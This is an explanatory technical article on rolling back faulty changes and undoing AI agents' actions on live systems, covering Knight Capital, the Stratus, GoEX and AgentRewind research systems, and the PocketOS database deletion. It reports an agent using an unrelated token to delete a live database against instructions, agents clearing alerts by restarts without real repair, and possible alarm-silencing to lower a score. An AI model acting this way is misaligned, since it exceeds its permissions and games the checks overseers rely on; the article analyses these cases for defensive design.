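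His main example is an outage of Amazon's retail website in about 2001. The site had started to show shipping speeds, which came from a supply-chain database that could not handle the site's traffic. Engineers put a cache on each web server, and if the cache failed, the server queried the database directly. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at around the same time, every server queried the database, and the database locked up. The whole website went down, and Amazon's warehouses worldwide stopped too because they used the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have seen pages with no shipping speeds.

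A test on one server would not have found the problem, because one server's queries did no harm. The cache had also hidden how much the website depended on it. AWS warns elsewhere that companies often shrink their databases after adding a cache, and the smaller databases can't handle the traffic they receive when the cache is lost.

Gabrielson recommends making the main program more reliable, letting the calling program retry, or sending data to servers before they need it. AWS, for example, sends access credentials to its customers' virtual servers in advance, and the credentials remain valid for many hours. If the delivery system breaks, the servers keep working without switching to a fallback.

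These alternatives protect well against broken machines and lost connections. They help less when the main program is a patch that an agent wrote ten minutes ago, because a retry runs the same faulty code and nobody has had time to make the patch reliable. A team making emergency changes therefore still needs something else to run.

When a fallback is essential, Gabrielson recommends using it all the time. The service runs both paths for every request and randomly chooses which answer to use, so a fault in either path shows up during normal operation. He calls this failover rather than fallback because both paths are equally valid. Running both also prevents a surge like the one in 2001, because each path already carries the full load. Colm MacCárthaigh, another Amazon engineer, calls the general pattern "constant work" in an article that All Things Distributed's *Standing on the shoulders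 of giants* (2023) reprints.

Sending only 1% of payments through the backup path would catch many bugs and cost much less than running everything twice. A team would still need a separate test at full load to find out whether the path can handle all the payments.

Most reduced services also can't be used continuously, because no company would put its customers into read-only mode at random or have clerks take payments by phone all year. The team has to rely on drills instead, which it can stage in the same way as tests of a kill switch. A useful drill would include the switch back to normal service, since a team that has practised only the switch to reduced service may be stuck in read-only mode after the patch is ready.

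## When does returning to the previous version work?

For many faulty changes, the best replacement is the previous version, because it has already served real customers. O'Reilly's *Generic mitigations* calls reinstalling an earlier version probably the most common remedy that works across many kinds of outage. The old version has to work with whatever the new one has changed around it, and it has to be safe to run. Emergency patches can break both conditions.

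### Bringing back the old code

Most release systems keep each build, the finished package that servers run, under its own version number. To roll back, the system installs an earlier build on every server and restarts the program. Suppose the payment service restarts 100 of its 1,000 servers at a time to preserve capacity, and each batch takes two minutes. The rollback then takes 20 minutes, and both versions run side by side until it finishes. The system should store the build itself, because rebuilding from the old source code could pull in newer versions of outside libraries.

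Keeping two parallel environments makes rollback faster. The old version stays on one set of servers while the new version runs on another, so the team can roll back by switching traffic to the old servers. Microsoft advises teams to add any capacity those servers need before redirecting traffic. The team must also leave the old servers unchanged. *On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* (2018) points out that switching to a backup system does not help if the same faulty change is already on it.

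A feature flag can restore the old code for a single function if the new build still contains that code. But it can't undo changes outside the code it controls, such as a library upgrade.

None of these methods restores the database. Parallel environments usually share a database, so even untouched servers may have to read data the new version wrote.

### What the old code has to work with

Suppose the payment service stores the status of each payment as a number: 1 for pending, 2 for paid and 3 for refunded. An agent's patch adds a "held" status as number 2, so paid becomes 3 and refunded becomes 4. After a rollback, the old code reads held payments as paid and newly paid ones as refunded, without reporting an error. It doesn't recognise 4 at all. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) reports that developers of HDFS,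 a widely used storage system, made the same kind of mistake with a list of storage types.

Messages can cause similar trouble. The old version may not be able to read the format of payments that the new version queued. A bank that has switched to the new version's message format may reject messages in the old format.

Zhang and colleagues examined 123 failures that occurred during upgrades of eight widely used systems for storing and processing data. In 63% of them, the old and new versions made incompatible assumptions about data. Of these mismatches, 60% involved stored data and 40% involved messages between machines. Twenty of the 123 failures lost or corrupted data, and two-thirds affected all or most users, compared with 24% of failures of all kinds in an earlier study. Old code can also fail this way. In one case, machines still running the old version of a database could not read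 an identifier in messages from upgraded machines and got stuck, which stopped the whole cluster.

The study counts failed upgrades rather than failed rollbacks, and users may not have reported failures that they solved by reinstalling the old version, so the sample could overrepresent failures that rollback doesn't fix. But a rollback is also a change of version, and it is harder in one respect. Developers can write new code to read old formats, but they could not have designed the old code to read formats that didn't exist yet.

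These failures are fairly easy to provoke in tests. Nearly 90% needed no special timing, none needed more than three machines, and more than 80% could occur between consecutive versions. Zhang and colleagues built a tool that runs a system's existing tests during an upgrade, and it found 20 previously unknown failures in four systems. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer tool that looks for mismatched data formats when storage systems upgrade. A team could test rollback similarly by starting the old version, upgrading, writing some data, reinstalling the old version and running its tests again.

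### Can a rollback button be safe?

Some engineers argue that no rollback button can be safe on a running service. The old code would have to work with databases, caches, customers' browsers and other running copies of the service, all of which have changed since it last ran. If a bad release puts text into a cache where the old code expects a number, the old code crashes too. A prominent button might also encourage developers to take more risks, and people may press it in a panic. On this view, teams should put new code behind disabled flags, turn it on gradually, and fix mistakes with small new releases.

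Restoring the old code doesn't by itself restore the service, because the old code has to deal with whatever data the new code wrote. Switching off a function with a flag has the same weakness, and writing a correction takes time, which is scarce during an attack. Rollback is safe only between certain versions, and engineers have to keep those versions compatible on purpose. For databases, they can do this by changing the data in stages.

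### Renaming a column without blocking the way back

Suppose an agent fixing the cardholder-name flaw decides to rename a database column from `card_name` to `cardholder_name`. This takes a migration, a script that changes a database's structure or contents. If the migration renames the column in a single step, any server still running the old code will get an error when it queries `card_name`. A canary release doesn't contain the damage, because all the servers use the same database. Even if only ten have the new code, the other 990 fail immediately. Rolling back the ten makes them fail too, and all 1,000 keep failing until somebody changes the column name back.

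Microsoft recommends that updates to a database's structure add things rather than replace them, and that the old and new forms coexist until the old one is safe to remove. For the renamed column, the steps would be:

1. Add an empty `cardholder_name` column, which the old code ignores.
2. Release a version that writes each name to both columns and still reads `card_name`.
3. Once every server runs that version, copy the older names into the new column and check that the two columns match.
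4. Release a version that reads `cardholder_name` but still writes to both.
5. When the team no longer expects to go back, release a version that doesn't use `card_name`, wait, and then delete the column.

Until step 5, the team can return to any earlier version, because `card_name` is still complete. If it returns to the original code, new names will go only into `card_name`, so the team will have to repeat step 3 before moving forward again. Once the step 5 version is live, `card_name` no longer receives new names, and the team would have to copy them into it before returning. After the column is deleted, the team would have to recreate it and fill it from `cardholder_name` before the old code could run.

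The new column also has to be optional. The old code will keep creating records without it, and the database would reject them if the column were required. Zhang and colleagues found this mistake in HDFS, where a new required field in messages caused errors during upgrades. The fix was to make the field optional.

These steps are too slow for an emergency. If the payment service has 200 million records and can safely copy 20,000 a second, step 3 alone takes nearly three hours. An emergency patch should therefore avoid changing the database if it can, and otherwise only add to it.

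A team can turn this into a rule for agents. Before an AI-written migration runs on a live database, the release system could require it to contain:

- only additions, with any deletion, renaming or tightening of limits left to a separate migration that a person approves later
- a list of the program versions that work with the database before and after the change
- a script that reverses the change, with a statement of what data it would discard
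- copying in small batches that somebody can pause, followed by a comparison of the old and new data
- a passing test in which the previous version reads and writes records after the new version has done so

Software can check some of this without understanding the patch, for example by rejecting any script that contains a command to delete or rename a column. The database can also block those commands from the agent's account. The reversing script needs careful reading, because the obvious way to undo the addition of a column is to delete it, which also deletes any information stored only there.

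Staged changes keep the data readable for the old code, but the data can still be wrong. If the patch records the wrong amount for a payment, both columns may hold that wrong amount. *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), which summarizes a study of Microsoft's Azure cloud, treats restoring or cleaning up data as a separate remedy from returning to earlier code.

### How Knight Capital's rollback made its losses worse

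Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 after a faulty software release. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), Knight had to update its order router for a new trading programme that would open at the New York Stock Exchange on 1 August. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market.

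The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares Power Peg had already traded, and did not retest the function. Without that count, Power Peg could no longer detect when an order was complete. The new software was meant to replace Power Peg and reused its flag, so that a "yes" would start the new function instead of the old one.

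Knight installed the software in stages from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Installing in stages probably revealed nothing because the new programme had not started. On 1 August, from about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

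The eighth server then read the flag in its old sense and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute over the 45 minutes.

While looking for the cause, Knight's staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly. Orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes" under its new meaning, but the restored code treated "yes" as the signal to run Power Peg, so those servers started running it too.

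Comparing the servers might have prevented this mistake, since only one of the eight was malfunctioning. Disconnecting the router would have stopped the trading whatever the cause, but the SEC found that technical staff had no clear guidance on when to do so. It also concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the whole failure. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

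### Knowing which version is running

Nobody at Knight realized that the eighth server was different. A failed rollback can also leave people mistaken about which version is running. *Audit-First Rollback Semantics for Safety-Critical Deployment Pipelines* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a release in which the monitoring software crashes after the new version has gone live. The record then shows a failed release, but the new version is still running. In another case, the rollback procedure fails, and the record wrongly shows that it succeeded.

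One approach is to prepare the rollback before the new version goes live. The release system saves the old settings, stores a procedure for restoring them, and sets a deadline for either accepting the new version or restoring the old one. If anything fails before the new version is accepted, the system attempts the rollback before writing the final record. It writes "rolled back" if the procedure succeeded and "failed" if it did not, so that a person knows to check.

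Qin and colleagues caused 1,200 failures at 12 points in a release. With their method, the record matched the live version in all 600 trials, and recovery usually took less than half a second. With a system that left the partial release running, the two matched in only 200 of 600 trials. That second figure depends on which failures the researchers chose to cause, so it is weak evidence of how often the record is wrong in ordinary systems. Their method also doesn't cover a crash that could happen after the rollback but before the machine writes the record. They designed it for systems such as robots, and they accept that web services often have good reason to leave a partial release running. Even so, a payment team needs an accurate record, especially if an agent will read it and decide what to do next.

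### How often rollback ends an incident

*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examines severe failures in a large Microsoft service. Satarin (2023), in a talk with the same title, gives the paper's figures for 152 incidents in Microsoft Teams. Engineers ended 22.4% of them by rollback, more than by any other method, 13.2% by correcting the configuration and 7.9% by correcting the code. Correcting code or configuration by hand took significantly longer than rolling back.

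Engineers still used rollback in only about 34 of the 152 incidents. Code bugs, configuration bugs and deployment errors caused about 80 of the incidents, so even if every rollback dealt with one of those, more than half of the 80 ended in some other way. Microsoft's own summary, Wang, Bansal and colleagues' *Towards Highly Reliable Services with AIOps*, reports that nearly 80% of the incidents caused by bugs ended without a code or configuration fix, but in Satarin's figures that share applies to all incidents.

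*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower share for Microsoft's generative-AI services. Engineers ended 15.2% of severe incidents by rollback, 7.6% by changing code, and 7.6% by adding or disabling features. Another 19.7% ended without intervention. Neither set of figures gives the success rate of rollback, because neither includes the number of unsuccessful attempts.

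Among incidents that followed a deployment, *Failures and Fixes* (2020) found that engineers released a correction in seven cases and rolled back in five, partly because a rollback may remove more than the defect. In another incident, responders kept the deployment that had triggered the failure because they couldn't see how it could have triggered it. An agent that needs a plausible cause before it acts could make the same mistake. If a failure starts just after a release and rolling back is safe, it is often better to roll back before looking for the explanation.

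### When the previous version is the one under attack

When the faulty change is a security patch, the old version isn't safe to run. The Microsoft studies do not count such cases separately, so it is hard to say how common they are.

Suppose the payment service's flaw is in the function that charges saved cards, and the emergency patch closes the flaw but charges some customers twice. A corrected patch will take an hour. As in the earlier example, the bad patch costs $20,000 a minute, and without it there is a 0.1% chance each minute of an attack that would cost $5 million. Closing the saved-card function stops both problems but loses $3,000 a minute in sales. If rollback takes two minutes and closing the function takes one, the expected costs are roughly:

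| Response | Cost before it takes effect | Cost for the rest of the hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the bad patch and repair it | none | $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Roll back | $40,000 | $290,000 | $330,000 |
| Close the saved-card function | $20,000 | $177,000 | $197,000 |

With these invented figures, closing the function is the best choice. Rolling back would be better than closing it if few attackers knew about the flaw, or if the function brought in most of the company's sales. Keeping the bad patch would be better than rolling back if the chance of a successful attack rose above about 0.4% a minute, which is quite possible once attacks have begun.

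The team can also combine responses, such as rolling back and adding a filter. If the filter stops four out of five attacks, the total cost falls to about $98,000, less than the cost of closing the function. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which a user evaded a size limit, and engineers both blocked the user and enforced the limit. But a filter is an emergency change too, and attackers may find a way around it.

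These options need preparation. The switch for turning off the saved-card function should already exist in the older version, because if the bad patch introduced it, rolling back removes it too. The security fix should also be released separately. If an agent bundles it with a faster payment screen and the screen fails, returning to the previous build needlessly removes the fix. Keeping the two separate is harder when several agents are changing the same service.

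Repairing forward means releasing another patch under the same pressure. *On Challenges of Cloud Monitoring* warns that this may be riskier than a rollback because developers have little time to test. Zhang and colleagues give an example from 29 February 2012, when a leap-day bug took down Microsoft's Azure cloud. An update meant to fix the problem was incompatible with a network component and caused another three-hour outage.

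During an attack, automatic rollback can restore a vulnerable build. A release system that monitors only the failure rate will do this when the rate rises, and an agent instructed to get the service running again may do the same. The release system could keep a list of builds with known security flaws and refuse to restore them unless a person approves. For those builds, it could automatically disable the affected function instead.

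## Can an AI agent's actions on a live system be undone?

A release system can restore an earlier build because it stores every build under a version number. Many of an incident-response agent's actions aren't versioned this way. The agent restarts servers, changes network rules, edits database records and deletes files, sometimes dozens of times in one incident. To undo this work, its software has to save the earlier state before each change, and it needs a way to restore that state and a rule for deciding when to do so.

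### Rewind, repair and replay

Engineers wanted this kind of undo long before AI agents existed. Mistakes by human operators were already causing an estimated 20% to 50% of system outages when Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, proposed giving operators an undo command like the one in a word processor. They built it for an e-mail server, and it works in three steps:

1. Rewind: the system returns all its stored data, from the operating system up, to a point before the damage.
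2. Repair: the operator fixes the cause and may change anything.
3. Replay: the repaired system processes the users' requests from the lost period again.

Replay is the main difference from restoring a backup, which would lose any mail that had arrived since the backup was made. To make replay possible, a program between the users and the server records each user's requests, such as deleting a particular message, rather than the resulting files. Copying those files back would overwrite the repair with damaged data. The server runs the same code for replay as for everyday requests, so bugs in that code are likely to show up before an emergency.

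Suppose the payment service ran a bad patch from 10:00 to 10:20. The company restores the 10:00 database, removes the patch and replays 20 minutes of requests, about 12 million of them. If the service can process 15,000 requests a second and new ones keep arriving at 10,000 a second, it needs 40 minutes to catch up. Every extra minute before somebody notices the fault adds two minutes of replay.

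Rolling back the database does not reverse card payments. If the service then simply replays those payments, it will charge customers twice. Brown and Patterson describe a milder form of this problem in *Rewind, Repair, Replay*. After an operator repairs a spam filter, replay may remove messages that users have already read. Their system ignores differences in data that nobody has seen and uses service-specific rules to compensate for differences that users have seen. They also warn that it is hard to determine which changes a system can recover from.

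The e-mail version slowed the server only slightly and could store days or weeks of requests on one disk. But it rewound the whole service as a single unit. A company with 1,000 servers and several databases would have to rewind them together, or face the domino effect that Randell and Xu describe.

### Undo combined with limits on damage

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GOEX*, applied undo to actions chosen by a language model. They argue that people can often judge a result more easily than the code that produces it. An agent could therefore act first and let a person check afterwards, as long as the person can reverse the action or knows that the possible damage is limited.

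The GoEX software offers two ways to undo an agent's change to a database. The first keeps the change provisional until a person accepts or cancels it. Cancelling is reliable because the database discards the change, but other users may have to wait in the meantime. The second makes the change immediately, so nobody has to wait, but it relies on the model to write a command that reverses the change, and that command may be wrong.

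For example, an agent might change every pending payment to "held". The obvious reversal changes every held payment to pending, including those the fraud team had already put on hold. GoEX can test a reversal on a miniature database first, but the model also designs that database. If the model includes no payments that were already held, the faulty reversal will pass the test.

For actions on outside services, GoEX keeps a table of actions and their reversals. If an action isn't in the table, the model writes a reversal for it, and GoEX records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as letting the model be wrong at most once. Even one mistake could be unacceptable for a payment ledger. Developers can instead fill in the table beforehand and restrict the agent to the actions in it, which is better for a live service.

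Some actions, such as sending an e-mail, cannot be undone. For these, GoEX limits which accounts the agent can use. A person may accept the risk of a misdirected pizza order but not want the agent to have access to their bank account. The limit is coarse because GoEX releases credentials by matching the service's name in the person's request. An agent with permission to send one e-mail could still send 10,000. Patil and colleagues present GoEX as a first step with open research questions, so it is better evidence that these tools can be built than that they work reliably.

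### How Stratus decides whether to keep a repair

In both designs, a person decides when to undo. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) automated that decision for agents that repair cloud services. Two of its four agents detect and diagnose failures and have read-only access, a third makes repairs, and a fourth undoes them.

Stratus's safety rule depends on a severity score:

*severity = w₁ × alerts + w₂ × violations + w₃ × lost machines*

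Violations are broken service commitments, such as missing a promised response time. The weights *w₁*, *w₂* and *w₃* can be any positive numbers. With weights of 1, 3 and 2, four alerts, three violations and one unhealthy machine give a severity of 15. A complete crash counts as infinite severity.

Each attempt at a repair is a transaction, a group of commands that Stratus either keeps or undoes as a whole:

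1. Stratus records a checkpoint.
2. The repair agent runs up to 20 commands.
3. Stratus measures severity again. If it is no higher than at the checkpoint, Stratus keeps the changes, which is called committing them. Otherwise it undoes them all.

The design assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the checkpoint exactly, and that no transaction exceeds 20 commands.

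Chen and colleagues try to enforce these assumptions in software. Stratus is supposed to refuse any command it can't reverse, or replace it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup location instead of deleting it. Before each change, it saves the old version of the affected object. To undo changes, it restores these versions, starting with the latest. The limit of 20 came from tests on four kinds of task, from detecting failures to repairing them. With OpenAI's GPT-4o model, Stratus solved none of the problems when limited to three steps and 53.5% when limited to ten. Results improved little beyond 15 steps.

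One worked example involves a faulty image, the packaged program from which a service starts. Severity is 15 at first. The agent shuts down all copies of the service, switches it to the new image and starts three copies. Severity rises to 24 during these steps and is 30 at the end. Because that is higher than the starting level, Stratus restores the old image and settings, and severity returns to 15. In another example, an upgrade raises severity from 15 to 22 but then lowers it to 11, so Stratus keeps the upgrade. Stopping at the first rise in severity would have prevented that repair.

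### Why the recorded severity never rises

Chen and colleagues prove that a failed repair cannot leave the system with a higher severity than it had when Stratus detected the failure. Severity is at most that starting level in every state that the agents see between transactions.

It is true of *s₀* by definition. Now suppose it is true of some state *sₙ*. The next state can come about in three ways:

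- An agent only reads information. The system does not change, so severity is still at most *b*.
- A transaction commits. The rule requires severity in *sₙ₊₁* to be no higher than in *sₙ*, so it is at most *b*.
- A transaction fails. Undo restores *sₙ* exactly, so severity is again at most *b*.

If the claim is true of one state, it is true of the next, and so of all of them. This is called proof by induction.

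The proof assumes a single writer so that no other agent's changes get mixed into a transaction. Its third case also requires exact undo. The inequality doesn't depend on the 20-command limit, but the limit stops a transaction from continuing indefinitely, as long as each command finishes. Stratus also blocks commands that open an interactive session, because they would wait forever for input. Without its command restrictions, about 10% of the commands GPT-4o issued would have hung.

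The undo rule keeps changes that leave severity the same as well as those that reduce it, so pointless edits can accumulate in a live system. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the agent as steadily improving the system.

### What the proof leaves out

The proof covers only the states visible to other agents, but users experience everything that happens during a transaction. In the faulty-image example, the repair begins by shutting down every copy of the service. Suppose an agent does the same to a payment service that is failing 5% of its requests. If the service is down for the whole attempt, which lasts three minutes, it loses 1.8 million requests, as many as the original fault would lose in an hour. The official record shows a severity of 15 both before and after the attempt.

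Retries multiply this harm, and Stratus can retry up to nine times. In one set of tests, it retried at least once on more than 80% of problems and at least five times on more than 30%. A team could reduce the damage by having the agent try each repair on ten servers first. The team could also cap the severity allowed during a transaction, but a cap of 20 would have blocked the successful upgrade, whose severity was 22 at one point.

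The proof also assumes that nothing except the agents changes the system's severity, a condition that is not among the three assumptions. In real systems, failures spread and traffic rises and falls, so severity can exceed *b* even if every agent follows the rules. The guarantee limits only the harm the agents add, and only if the score can separate that harm from the effects of everything else.

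Exact undo is the least realistic assumption. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard for an application's own data and for effects outside the system. A full restoration would also erase every payment customers made during the attempt. Stratus avoids this by restoring only the objects the agent changed, such as the image and the number of copies. But if the faulty program wrote wrong amounts to the ledger, those amounts remain. Brown and Patterson's replay could correct the ledger without losing the customers' payments, but only in a service that had been recording every request.

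### Clearing alerts without fixing the fault

Severity is measured by symptoms, and an agent can remove symptoms without repairing anything. Stratus itself used the restart loop that Clark and colleagues criticise, which clears the alert in 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems. In those problems, the test software had attached the fault to one running copy of a program and did not recognise the replacement, so a restart made the fault disappear. Stratus with GPT-4o solved nine of the 18 problems, and restarting appears to account for eight of them. A wrong setting or a failing disk would still have been there after the restart.

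An agent could also lower the score by turning off an alarm or raising the threshold that triggers it. The repair agent should therefore not have permission to change alarms, for the same reason that it should not control its own kill switch.

Combining different checks makes it harder for a failed repair to pass by accident. Before Stratus treats a repair as finished, it checks that the original alert has cleared, that user requests succeed and that the system's components are healthy. In one test, a service was running the wrong program. All its components looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. The agent kept working and found the cause, after which none of 120 requests failed. Still, all three checks can pass after a restart that has only postponed the failure, so a team should check again later.

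### How much undo helps

Chen and colleagues ran Stratus with and without undo on repair problems from two benchmarks, using GPT-4o:

| Version of Stratus | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Undo a failed attempt, then retry | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| Retry without undoing | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| One attempt only | 15.4% | 11.1% |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless the agent first undid its failed attempt. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs leave the system in a worse state, which makes the next attempt harder. Undoing failed attempts also saved time. The full version of the agent averaged 14 minutes per problem, compared with 20 for the version that retried without undoing.

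Undo made no difference to the success rate on ITBench. This may be because a restart was enough to fix most of the solvable problems. ITBench also mainly checks whether alerts have cleared, so it would not penalise harmful changes left by earlier attempts.

The AIOpsLab result is striking but rests on a small number of problems. The full version solved nine, and the version without undo solved three. The full version's success rate also ranged from 33% to 69% depending on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is, and the comparison used the best setting. Even the lowest rate is above the 23% without undo, so undo probably helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

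The later SREGym results are mixed. Clark and colleagues credit undo for Stratus's lead in repairs when there was no noise. With noise, its repair rate using Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, below Claude Code's 76.3%.

How Stratus judges its own attempts may be partly responsible. Suppose a temporary disturbance adds 5 to severity. If it starts during a repair that removes 4, severity rises by 1 and the rule undoes a good repair. If it ends during a change that adds 4, severity falls by 1 and the rule keeps a harmful change. Clark and colleagues did not test this explanation, and wrong diagnoses caused by noise could matter more. An agent could still guard against such misjudgements by repairing only some of the servers first and comparing them with the rest, as in a canary release.

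### Taking the agent back as well

Stratus restores the system after a failed attempt, but the agent's memory may still contain the reasoning that led to the mistake. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that restores both to the same earlier point. Each time the agent makes a decision, the software saves any changes to files in the agent's working folder, along with its working memory, which is the text the agent has read and written so far.

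When the agent gets stuck, it chooses a checkpoint and writes a note about what it has learned. AgentRewind then restores the files and memory and adds the note. It doesn't repeat the commands from before the checkpoint, because their results are already in the log.

Zhuang and colleagues tested this on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering assignments. Each assignment has five to 12 requirements, and after every submission the agent learns the first requirement it has not met. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of the assignments when it carried on after a mistake, and 87.8% when it used AgentRewind.

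One assignment, which they ran with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, shows why. The agent had to repair an astronomy library and then catalogue some images without altering six deliberately damaged test files. Under all three methods in the comparison, an agent at some point made an error that spoiled its work:

- The agent that carried on ran the catalogue tool with a wrong setting, which overwrote the six files. It could not recreate them exactly.
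- The agent that started from scratch after each failure got the files back but lost its completed repair. It failed 26 times.
- The agent with AgentRewind also used the wrong setting. It returned to the moment before it ran the tool, kept the repair, and met all ten requirements.

The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark from other researchers, where AgentRewind raised the success rate from 78.7% to 83.1%. This smaller gain may be a better guide to ordinary work, since MettleBench is hard partly because it includes operations that standard tools can't reverse.

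In a test where AgentRewind restored the agent's memory but not the files, the success rate fell to 43.9%, below the 62.2% of the agent that never rewound. The agent's memory then described files that had since changed. An incident-response agent would have a similar problem if it issued refunds and then returned to a checkpoint from before them. It would not remember the refunds and might issue them again. Its note should therefore list every action that had an effect outside the restored system.

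AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so it can't reverse network requests, calls to outside services or changes in running programs. The agent also needs outside checks to recognize that it is stuck. MettleBench supplies these after every submission, but a live system may give no clear signal for hours.

### Rehearsing in a sandbox

Other tools can save running programs as well as files. DeltaBox, another system from 2026, does this efficiently for sandboxes, the isolated environments in which agents often work, according to Zhuang and colleagues. Efficiency matters if an agent needs a checkpoint at every step. With a 50-gigabyte environment and 50 steps, full copies would take up 2,500 gigabytes. If each step changes 100 megabytes, one full copy plus the changes would take up only 55 gigabytes.

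Fast checkpoints let an agent test a repair on a copy of the service, rewind the copy after each failure and apply only the successful version to the live system. This would spare users most of the hidden harm in Stratus's method. But a copy without real traffic won't reveal a fault that appears only under load, such as the overloaded database that took down Amazon's website in 2001. The team also has to cut the copy off from the card network, or the test could move real money.

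### Old notes that survive a rollback

Many agents keep notes, permissions and unfinished tasks from one session to the next. Suppose an agent ends an outage by disabling a security check and records this as the standard fix. Engineers turn the check back on, but nobody corrects the note. When the same alarm sounds a month later, the agent disables the check again.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works relevant to agents with this kind of lasting memory. Of these, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 (6%) offered any way to roll back decisions that the information had affected. None reported how often recovery succeeded after the information became corrupted, or what resources it required.

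Ding and colleagues call their counts estimates rather than a census, but the gap is probably real because many of their searches specifically targeted rollback and related topics. Their survey mostly covers memory rather than repairs to live services, so it doesn't show how many incident-response agents have an undo function. Until better tools exist, a team that reverses an agent's repair should also search the agent's notes for mentions of that repair.

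### Offsetting what nobody can erase

Some effects will remain after the best possible undo. For the payment service, they might include the following:

| What the agent or its patch did | What the company can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a network rule | Restore the old rule | Attackers who got in while it was open |
| Wrote a wrong amount in the ledger | Correct the amount | Statements and transfers based on it |
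| Charged a card twice | Refund the second charge | Overdraft fees and missed rent |
| E-mailed customers a false warning | Send a correction | Customers who acted on the first message |
| Sent customer records to a stranger | Warn the customers and replace any exposed passwords | The stranger's copy |

Chen and colleagues accept that some operations need compensating actions such as refunds, which Stratus's simple undo does not provide. Compensation requires a complete record of what happened, stored where a rollback won't erase it. If a company restores its database to a point before it double-charged customers, it may delete its only record of whom it owes.

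Compensating actions can go wrong too. Suppose the patch charged 2,000 customers twice, and the refund job crashes after 1,200 refunds. If somebody restarts it from the beginning, those 1,200 customers get two refunds. To prevent this, each refund can include the ID of the charge it offsets, and the payment system can reject a second refund with the same ID. Some refunds will still fail, for instance because a customer has closed the account, and staff will have to handle those by hand.

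If an agent writes the refund job during the incident, that job is another emergency change that could contain a fault. It is safer for engineers to write and test a compensating action for each type of outside effect before they let an agent cause it. If no adequate compensation exists, as with leaked records, the agent should need a person's approval to cause the effect or have no permission to cause it at all.

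Delay can make some effects reversible. If outgoing e-mails wait in a queue for ten minutes, the system can discard them if the transaction fails in that time. Similarly, a business can reserve money on a customer's card and collect it later. If a faulty patch has only reserved a duplicate payment, the company can cancel the reservation instead of issuing a refund, although the customer can't spend that money until the bank releases it.

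## How can backups survive a mistake by the agent?

An agent whose credentials reach a company's backups can destroy them along with the live data. This seemed to have happened in April 2026 to PocketOS, a small company whose software handles reservations, payments and customer records for car-rental firms.

### How PocketOS lost its database

The fullest account comes from the company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. On Friday 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which engineers use for testing. The deletion then happened in four steps:

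1. The agent ran into a credential that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
2. It looked for an API token, a password that programs use to send commands, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains.
3. The token also worked for every other Railway command. The agent sent `volumeDelete`, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
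4. The volume held the live database. According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they went too.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane restored the newest backup he could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation e-mails. The old copy also did not match outside systems. The payment company Stripe was still billing new customers who were missing from PocketOS's restored database.

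Cursor and PocketOS had both instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation after the event.

### What came back, and who was at fault

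Crane posted a public alert to Railway's managers within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. On Sunday he announced that Railway had recovered it. He and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restoration took 30 minutes, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*. Cooper counted from the time the two men got in touch, so his figure leaves out the day or more before that.

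Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case of events such as a data-centre failure, its employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. He adds that the agent's command made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable on the control panel. His wording leaves open whether they still existed, and neither he nor Cooper makes clear which backups Railway restored.

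Accounts also differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. Abdelwahab says it recovered everything, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data was recovered "apparently in full". But Techzine reported that PocketOS could not fully recover the last few months of data, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss". Both of these reports match Crane's first post and probably derive from it. The later account of a full recovery is more credible because the customer and the host agree on it, although no outsider seems to have checked it.

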